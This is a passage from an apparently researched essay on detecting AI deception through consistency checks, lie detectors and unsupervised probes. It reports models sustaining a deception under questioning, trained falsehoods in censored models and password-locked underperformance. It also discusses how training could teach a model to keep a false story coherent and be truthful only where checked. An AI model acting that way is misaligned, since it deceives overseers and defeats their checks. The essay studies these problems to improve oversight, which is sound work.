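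A model's admission of error can be misleading. One of Wang and colleagues' models solved mathematics problems well only if the prompt contained a password. When the password was missing, they let the model write the user's next message as well as its own reply. It admitted an error after 77 percent of its wrong solutions, but also after 40 percent of its correct ones. If half the solutions were wrong, only about 66 percent of admissions would follow a wrong solution. By the measure used in the experiments on people, an admission's diagnostic value is about 1.9.

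In both Anthropic studies, the researchers mostly created the pressure themselves or trained the model to lie. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied falsehoods that developers had already trained into released models. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers asked two of these models 90 questions, ten times each.

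Asking fresh copies of a model the same question can expose a falsehood that the model doesn't always tell. If each answer has a 20 percent chance of being true, ten separate answers will include at least one that is true about 89 percent of the time. But most of the ten will still be false, so a rater who can't verify any of them can tell that something is wrong but not which answer to believe. Casademunt and colleagues counted a fact as revealed only if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. By that standard, the smaller of the two models revealed 26 percent of the facts. After training on honest answers about unrelated topics, it revealed 73 percent, so it had known much more than it usually said.

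They started with 960 questions and kept those on which the larger model was least accurate, preferring ones that sometimes produced a truthful answer over ones that it always refused. The results show that falsehoods learned in training can be unstable, but selecting questions partly for their mixed answers makes the falsehoods look less stable than they would in an average sample.

When their own answers were presented as someone else's, both models could judge whether they were false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Asking a direct follow-up question also helped identify the larger model's false answers, though with more false alarms. The smaller model admitted to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so believing its confessions would have been worse than ignoring them. Training shapes confessions too, so a model that has learned that truthful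 statements about a subject are unacceptable may well apologize for making one.

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave models goals that conflicted with their developers' wishes. It then questioned the models that had secretly acted on those goals, staying in the same conversation. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85 percent of follow-up questions. A model can read everything it has already said in a conversation, so it can repeat its earlier story, as human liars do, without having to remember it.

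### Lie detection with unrelated questions

Some methods look for lies without looking for contradictions. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 lie about factual questions, then asked it a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. They fed the answers to logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate the probability that the model had just lied. The detector didn't need the correct answer to the original question. It also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies in other situations, such as a sales conversation.

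A model's answers to unrelated questions can all be compatible with a lie and still follow a pattern that is more common after lying, so a coherent falsehood could be detectable even if it passes a consistency check. But the pattern might come from the instruction to lie, or from playing a dishonest character. It would then be missing when a model gives a falsehood as its normal answer. A policy that always pleases the rater may have no separate honest mode to compare with.

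Later work suggests that trained detectors work poorly on new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models on half of the kinds of lie to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on the rest. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. *Liars' Bench* (2025), which they cite, also found that detectors failed to carry over from one kind of lie to another.

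Hopkins and colleagues asked about the lie directly, so they didn't retest the unrelated questions. Still, their detectors seem to have learned surface features of particular settings. A detector trained on models hiding one ability worked on models hiding another, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on lies told in a role. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector worked on several new kinds of lie, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that the method would detect a false answer that a model gives routinely.

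### Does consistency get cheaper with ability?

Among people, coordinating a false story seems to be a skill that develops with age. Pairs of lying adults usually agree with each other at least as well as truthful pairs when they can predict the questions, whereas pairs of lying children and young adolescents agree less. Younger liars may be less aware of the need to appear consistent, and less able to do it. The doctoral thesis on consistency also found that familiarity with an event helps both liars and truth-tellers. A model that knows a lot about restaurants can invent a plausible account of a lunch, including the seating, more easily than one that knows little.

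So far, though, tests on models mostly suggest that greater ability does not make a model's falsehoods hard to get around. The largest Qwen3 model was the best at identifying its own lies. Casademunt and colleagues also tried their best prompting methods on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the models revealed many more facts and told fewer lies.

I don't think these results show that deception becomes harder as models improve. Most of the models had learned to say something false, or were under pressure to do so, but nobody had rewarded them for maintaining the falsehood under questioning. A model also needs to be able to recognize contradictions in order to remove them before it answers. A more capable model could therefore be easier to expose until training gives it a reason to protect its story, and harder after that.

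Training on consistency checks could give a model both a reason to keep a false story straight and practice at doing so. Human liars struggle with unexpected questions, such as where everyone sat at a dinner, because they haven't prepared answers. A model in training may answer millions of related questions and adjust after each penalty, until few questions of that kind are unexpected. Developers can still test it with unfamiliar questions if they leave some kinds out of training, for instance by training with written answers and testing with diagrams. They would also need some questions whose answers they can verify, without the model being able to tell which ones those are. Otherwise it could learn to tell the truth only where someone can check and to keep its story coherent everywhere else.

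## What consistency checks find in very strong models

Consistency checks should be most useful when nobody can verify a model's answers, either because the model is better at the task than any person or because the facts are not yet known. Researchers have looked for contradictions in chess engines, which already play far better than people, and in forecasting models, which answer questions about events that have not happened. Once the outcomes of the forecasts are known, researchers can also check whether consistent answers tend to be correct.

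### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a check as a pair of relations, P and Q. P is a relation between inputs that a person can confirm. Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. A model f is consistent if its own answers also satisfy Q, for all inputs:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

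Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning a football World Cup. A team must get through the group stage to win, and an event can't be more probable than another event it requires, so Argentina's chance of getting through must be at least 50 percent. If the model puts that chance at 40 percent, at least one of its two answers is wrong. The tester can't tell which, and both may be wrong.

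We learn much less from a pass than from a failure. Answers of 50 and 60 percent pass, and so do 1 and 2 percent, or 90 and 95 percent. If 10,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the model probably breaks the rule on fewer than 0.03 percent of pairs of that kind, but all 20,000 answers could still be wrong.

### Contradictions in a chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It scores a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. People can't check these scores, but they know some rules that correct scores must follow. Fluri and colleagues tested four:

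- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the move that Leela recommends should not change it either, because the score already assumes the best play.
- Swapping the two sides' positions and the player to move should not change it.
- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change it.

They applied the first three rules to 400,000 positions from master-level games. The fourth rule needs positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 of them. The table shows how often two scores that should match differed by more than a given amount.

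| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0 percent, because the move let White force checkmate.

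The first row looks worst partly because the researchers compared each board with seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference, which gave each board several chances to fail. The second row includes some small differences that aren't errors, since a game becomes slightly more predictable with every move.

Leela becomes more consistent when it searches more. The figures above come from searches of 400 nodes, roughly the number of positions the engine examines. With 3,200 nodes, recommended-move failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. Failures over 0.1 fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percent, which is still about 2,000 of the 400,000 positions.

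Searching deliberately for failures finds more of the serious ones than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the boards with the largest contradictions, combines them and alters them slightly. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, differences over 0.75 appeared in about one in 1,100 of the algorithm's boards, compared with about one in 10,000 random boards. The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did, because it selected for large ones.

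A chess player who uses Leela questioned whether the tested versions were superhuman, since the engine normally searches far more positions than it did in the tests. On the critic's computer, it found a clear win in both versions of one mirrored example in a few seconds, after searching about 12,000 nodes. One of the researchers replied with a rough estimate that a 2021 version played at a rating of about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, higher than any human has reached. The critic then accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes. The tests therefore did find contradictions in a superhuman player, but at least some of them disappear when the engine searches a little longer.

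Leela isn't trained on raters' approval, so these contradictions are ordinary mistakes. They are a problem for the argument that a truthful policy is automatically consistent, because even a model with a very good understanding of the game can give different answers to equivalent questions.

A weaker model can also do better than a stronger one on some consistency checks, since a model can "fail consistently", as Fluri and colleagues put it. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, can score positions with a neural network or with an older handwritten formula. With the same amount of search, the version with the formula is much weaker. It failed far more often on rotated boards (25.9 percent of boards compared with 7.5 percent, for differences over 0.05), but slightly less often on recommended moves (23.2 percent compared with 25.6 percent).

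### Early tests on forecasts and bail

The same researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models long since replaced by newer ones. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its negation, that means the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 53 percent of negation checks, and GPT-4 on 11 percent. GPT-4 was also more consistent on reworded questions and on quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest by a given year. It improved only slightly on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. GPT-4 had strong violations on 59 percent of those checks, compared with 69 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo.

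Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its rate of strong negation violations to 3 percent, but its rate of violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. That increase could be chance, since the test had only 104 questions, but the results showed no sign that improving one kind of consistency improved the others.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants, then changed the defendants' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the person with the original record but granted it to the same person with a worse one. They suggest that failures were less common here because each case consisted of only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule to everyone. Such a rule would pass most consistency checks even if it were bad law.

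### Putting a price on a contradiction

Counting violations doesn't show how serious they are, and scores for different rules may not be comparable. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) solves both problems by calculating how much money a trader could make from a model's contradictions.

Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. A trader sells one ticket on each for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.2 either way. If the prices added up to 0.8, the trader could make the same profit by buying both tickets. If they add up to 1, no combination of these bets guarantees a profit.

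Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is free of Dutch books exactly when it fits some probability distribution. A trader's guaranteed profit therefore measures inconsistency for any combination of such rules, and a tester can calculate it before any of the events happen.

In the version that Paleka and colleagues use, prices change as the trader trades. Moving an event's price from F to p earns log(p/F) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it does not. For an event A and its negation, the largest profit the trader can guarantee is

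$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(A)\,(1-F(\neg A))} + \sqrt{(1-F(A))\,F(\neg A)}\right)$$

where F(A) and F(¬A) are the model's probabilities and log is the natural logarithm. With 0.7 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.60 and 0.40 and earns 0.043 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01, which corresponds to prices of about 0.5 and 0.6.

Because of the logarithms, errors near certainty are penalized more heavily. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but the guaranteed profit from the first pair is more than five times as large. This makes sense because a forecaster who says 1 percent when the other answer implies 11 percent is wrong about the odds by a factor of more than ten.

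Paleka and colleagues applied ten rules to questions from forecasting websites and news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 percent of the negation checks on questions from the websites.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

The standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with the guaranteed profits for a range of models. In the table, a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

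| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule says that the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both. It may predict accuracy better because it is harder to satisfy without knowing anything. A model that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional check, because the rule requires it to answer 25 percent for both.

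The researchers tested only a few models, and part of the correlation may arise because more capable models do better at both tasks. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they gave each model 60 days of the stock's returns and asked 14 separate questions about the next day's return, such as whether it would be within a certain range. Their profit measure limits the trader to total bets of 1, so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.1. This score also equals the smallest adjustment that makes all the forecasts consistent, with an adjustment measured by the largest change to any single forecast.

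The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that making the forecasts consistent required changing at least one of them by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

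GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent model, though it was neither the newest nor the most capable. It dates from August 2025, and the comparison included three later models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Stock returns are a narrow test, and the ranking might differ on other subjects. Some of the newer models may also have seen the relevant returns in training. That could have improved their accuracy, but it would not explain their inconsistency, since a model that had memorized the outcomes could give perfectly consistent answers.

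Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly consistent. None of the models they tested behaved like that. The correlation comes from models that developers had not trained to pass these checks, and it could weaken if developers started training models to pass them.

### Does removing contradictions improve accuracy?

Repairing an inconsistent set of forecasts brings it closer to the truth, by an amount that is easy to calculate. The consistent pair closest to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares these two pairs with another consistent pair.

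| Event and negation | Total squared error if the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The repair reduces the total error by 0.02 whatever happens. The same method works for any set of linear rules, such as probabilities adding up to 1 or one probability not exceeding another. The real outcomes always obey these rules, so moving to the nearest forecasts that obey them cannot increase the total squared error. The guaranteed improvement equals the squared distance that the forecasts move. It is small here because the forecasts move only a short way, and the outcome affects the error far more. If the event happens, the consistent third pair has a much larger error than the contradictory first pair.

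The guarantee also applies only to the total. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 point at 40 percent, and by at least 5 points at 50 percent. The nearest consistent answer is 45 percent for both. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, this repair improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was already right.

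Early attempts to fix inconsistent forecasts had little success. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues tried several methods on GPT-5.1 with access to web search. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation and a series of increasingly general versions. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts together. Its training loss gave about equal weight to accuracy on real outcomes, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts.

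| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations between nested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, no consistency penalty | −9.7% | −37% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |

Lower is better in both columns. The first two methods removed every contradiction, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. The trained model improved accuracy by much more, and did just as well without the consistency penalty, since the difference between 9.3 and 9.7 percent could easily be due to chance. Removing the penalty also doubled the weight on accuracy, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the penalty's effect. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from training on real outcomes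 and reading the reasoning, while the penalty mainly made the answers agree.

Training for accuracy can also produce consistency as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues rewarded a small model for accurate forecasts on questions drawn from news articles. They scored each forecast separately, but the model's answers to long-range questions also became more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training on outcomes can reduce the guaranteed profit a trader could make from a model's inconsistent answers, even though the training doesn't target that profit.

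### Asking the same question several times

The simplest consistency check repeats a single question. P is the condition that the questions are identical, and Q is the condition that the answers mean the same thing. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this idea to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that a model makes up more or less at random.

Their method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" therefore belong in one group. The method then calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups. A simple version is

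$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If a model says ten times that a painter was born in Lyon, H is 0. If it says Lyon four times, Paris three times and Rome three times, H is about 1.57, and the model is probably guessing.

A model that has learned the wrong city, or that gives the city it expects raters to believe, will give the same wrong answer every time, and its semantic entropy H will again be 0. Semantic entropy can show that a model has no settled answer, but not whether a settled answer is true or is what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to arbitrary errors and exclude lies, as well as mistakes learned from bad data.

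A tester who only repeats questions will also miss some contradictions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same forecasting questions four times each and found strong violations in 6 percent of cases. When they worded each question four different ways, the rate was about 30 percent. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability all five times for 95 percent of questions, and averaging its repeated answers removed only a little of the inconsistency. A model can therefore give nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question, while its answers to different questions conflict.

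### Is a contradiction a sign of lying?

The researchers who ran the chess tests thought GPT-4's contradictions almost certainly came from flaws in its world model and reasoning, not from lying. They expected honest mistakes to become rarer as models improve, which would make a contradiction a better sign of a lie.

The evidence that contradictions become rarer as models get stronger is mixed. Leela's answers contradicted each other less often with more search, and GPT-4's did so less often than GPT-3.5-turbo's on most checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the language models tested did very well on two simple checks, one of which required an outcome to be at least as probable as any outcome that implies it. But Andrews and Sarkar still found contradictions in 2026, and how they asked the questions made a large difference.

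GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one prompt. When the questions were asked separately, adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had just had coffee, made the contradictions worse. A remark that the user's gut feeling was 70 percent had one of the largest effects. Irrelevant remarks could increase the trader's profit about tenfold.

Whether contradictions become a better sign of lying depends on how often both lying and honest models contradict themselves. In the made-up figures below, a tester starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model is lying, then finds a contradiction.

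| Models | Honest model fails the check | Lying model fails the check | Chance of lying after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Stronger, no better at lying consistently | 1% | 30% | 77% |
| Stronger, and better at lying consistently | 1% | 3% | 25% |

In the second row, the researchers' prediction is right. In the third row, a contradiction is no better evidence than it was for the weaker models, and 97 percent of lying models pass the check. The chess and forecasting tests can't show which row is more realistic, because the models had no reason to lie, so the tests measured only honest mistakes. Researchers who questioned lying models did find contradictions, but mostly in models that nobody had trained to keep their stories consistent.

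## Whether neural networks tell a consistent truth from a consistent falsehood

If a false set of answers is as consistent as the true one, a consistency check can't tell them apart, and the result depends on which set a network learns more easily. Researchers have tested this by training small networks on self-contradictory text and by searching inside larger networks for consistent answers.

### Two solutions to every problem

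The most direct test is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint. Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. His main experiments used models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. His largest model had 3.08 billion. Commercial models have far more, and he makes no claims about them.

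In one set of training texts, the errors were random and could not be predicted from the problem. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of the same type. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, while a false rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets by 3 gives 2x + 5.

Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the probability it gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. That comparison is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text, where half the answers are correct and the other half are divided equally among ten errors. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each error 5 percent, so it appears to prefer the truth although it has no such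 preference.

Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that his problem generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that merely reproduces frequencies scores 50 percent on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Same, solutions of equal length | Usual comparison, random errors |
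|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer has a modest advantage over random errors, much smaller than the usual comparison suggests. A second set of problems from a different generator gave almost the same result, 59.4 percent.

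Small models spread some of their probability over errors they have never seen, so the low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they preferred random errors. Krestnikov also trained models on problems with no wrong solutions. The 86-million-parameter model then gave the correct answer a share of 99.7 percent, but the smallest gave it only 64.1 percent.

The correct answer had no advantage at any size over the answer from the coherent false rule. Its share was slightly below 50 percent, partly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average. A model computes the probability of a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its characters, so shorter solutions tend to score higher. When Krestnikov kept only problems whose solutions had equal length, about half of the shortfall disappeared. He draws no conclusion from the rest.

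The frequency of an error also mattered more when the error was coherent. When the false rule produced 60 percent of the solutions, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 percent, this rose to 90 percent. Random errors had less influence, even when they were the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer had a share of 36.1 percent at 86 million parameters, compared with the 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

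Krestnikov found no preference for the truth in ordinary prose either. He took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons. He could not control for length in this test, so it is weaker evidence than the mathematics results.

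### Compression or predictability

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A network that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it. Random errors have no short description, so the network must memorize each one, but a false rule can be as short as the true one. If compression were the mechanism, networks should favor the truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated. An earlier version of the preprint claimed to show this, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim.

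His main evidence came from texts with several false rules, one of which he picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct answer's success in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent. But when he later measured the correct answer's share of the probability, it barely changed, going from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The models had split the same probability between two errors, so each error lost to the correct answer more often.

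A newer experiment kept a single false rule but varied how much a model had to store to apply it. The rule added a number from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the result of a multiplication. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one error in the training text rose from 55.6 percent with the smallest table to 71.8 percent with the largest, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. A model that hasn't learned the table divides its probability among the entries, so any single error is again easier to beat.

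The one-entry table also produced an exception to the main result. Adding the same number every time is a coherent rule, yet the correct answer beat it at every model size, with a share of 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Coherence alone therefore does not determine whether a network filters out a falsehood. The false rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it loses when his other false rules don't.

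He has better evidence that predictability matters. In another experiment, he chose the added number from a ten-entry table according to one digit visible in the problem, so a model could learn which error to expect. Across models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 55 to 57 percent against random errors, 49 to 51 percent against a single false rule, and 43 to 45 percent when the digit determined the error. When two or three digits determined the error, which is harder to learn, the share was 48 to 49 percent.

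These figures don't mean that the models preferred the false answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had about 43 percent of the probability, the error that the digit selected had about 24 percent, and other errors shared the remaining third. The model may have favored the false system as a whole or just been less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov deleted the trained models and kept only ratios of probabilities, so he can't tell which.

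The experiment is still relevant to training on ratings, because a rater's mistakes are often predictable from the question and from what the rater has said. Friedl and colleagues proved that maximizing reward favors reproducing such mistakes, and Krestnikov's results suggest that training to predict text does little to counteract this. But his models were trained on true and false solutions in equal proportion, with little else to learn. Ordinary training text links a true fact to many others, and a false rule about algebra lacks those links.

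### Looking for truth inside a network

Models trained on ordinary text already contain a great deal of knowledge, and consistency might be enough to pick it out. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without using correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a model's internal calculations instead of its output.

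The method first turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the method could succeed just by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No".

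They then train a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. They treat this number as the probability that the text is true. The model itself doesn't change. For n questions, the probe's loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2 \right)$$

where p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. The first term is a consistency check: the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to 0.

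| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss is the same for a confident "Yes" as for a confident "No", so a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Something else has to determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result. A few questions with known answers would normally be enough to determine which end is which.

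Burns and colleagues argue that the method should find truth because few other features of a network are consistent in this way. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" both mention animals, but only the first is true.

CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they didn't favor one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

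Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that the model retained knowledge of the correct answers even when its output was wrong. But they report that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

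One comparison by Burns and colleagues raises doubts about how much consistency contributed. They took the difference between the two activations for each question and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most. Classifying answers by their position along this direction was 70.1 percent accurate, almost as good as CCS, without any consistency term. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of these models. It may also mean that CCS worked because truth was prominent rather than because truth is consistent.

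### Consistent features that aren't knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue for the second reading. They first prove that many features satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, equal to 1 or 0, such as whether the question has more than ten words. Define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its loss on each question is

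$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

This probe answers "Yes" to every long question and "No" to every short one, and no probe can have a lower loss. A second theorem shows that, with a small correction to the loss, any probe, even an imperfect one, has a counterpart that gives any chosen set of answers and has exactly the same loss.

The proof works because CCS only compares each answer with its own opposite. For 20 yes-or-no questions, all of the roughly one million possible sets of answers pass this check. A rule that linked different questions would rule out many of them, so the theorems are weaker evidence about richer consistency checks than about CCS. They also show only that a probe exists for each set of answers. A simple probe might be unable to produce most of these sets, and training might never find the probes that produce the rest.

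Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly, and so did PCA.

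A probe can satisfy the consistency term by combining the added word with the answer, even though the word is the same in both versions of a question. It can give a high score to "positive" after "Banana" and to "negative" after "Shed", so the score reverses whenever the answer does.

No real dataset would contain such a feature, so they tested one closer to the problem with raters. They added a sentence to the prompt giving a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, who was described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and no longer classified the reviews. With another model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

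In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question. It showed her identifying the topics of other texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers expected of Alice about companies, but answered correctly about other topics. PCA, which lacks CCS's consistency term, mostly gave correct answers.

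A probe that predicts Alice's opinion is much like the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. But the experiments with her stated opinion don't quite prove that the probes found a representation of her beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes might simply have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word in her opinion.

They also discuss a 2022 reply from Burns, who accepted that some other features would pass the checks but expected so few that researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues speculate that there are many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. More consistency rules would eliminate features like "Banana"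 but might leave these in place. Nobody has counted such features in a large model.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distraction by sorting the activations into groups and subtracting each group's own average. If the texts with "Banana" form one group and those with "Shed" another, this removes most of the difference between them. It helps only if the unwanted feature divides the activations into groups that the method can find.

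### Labels that predict one another

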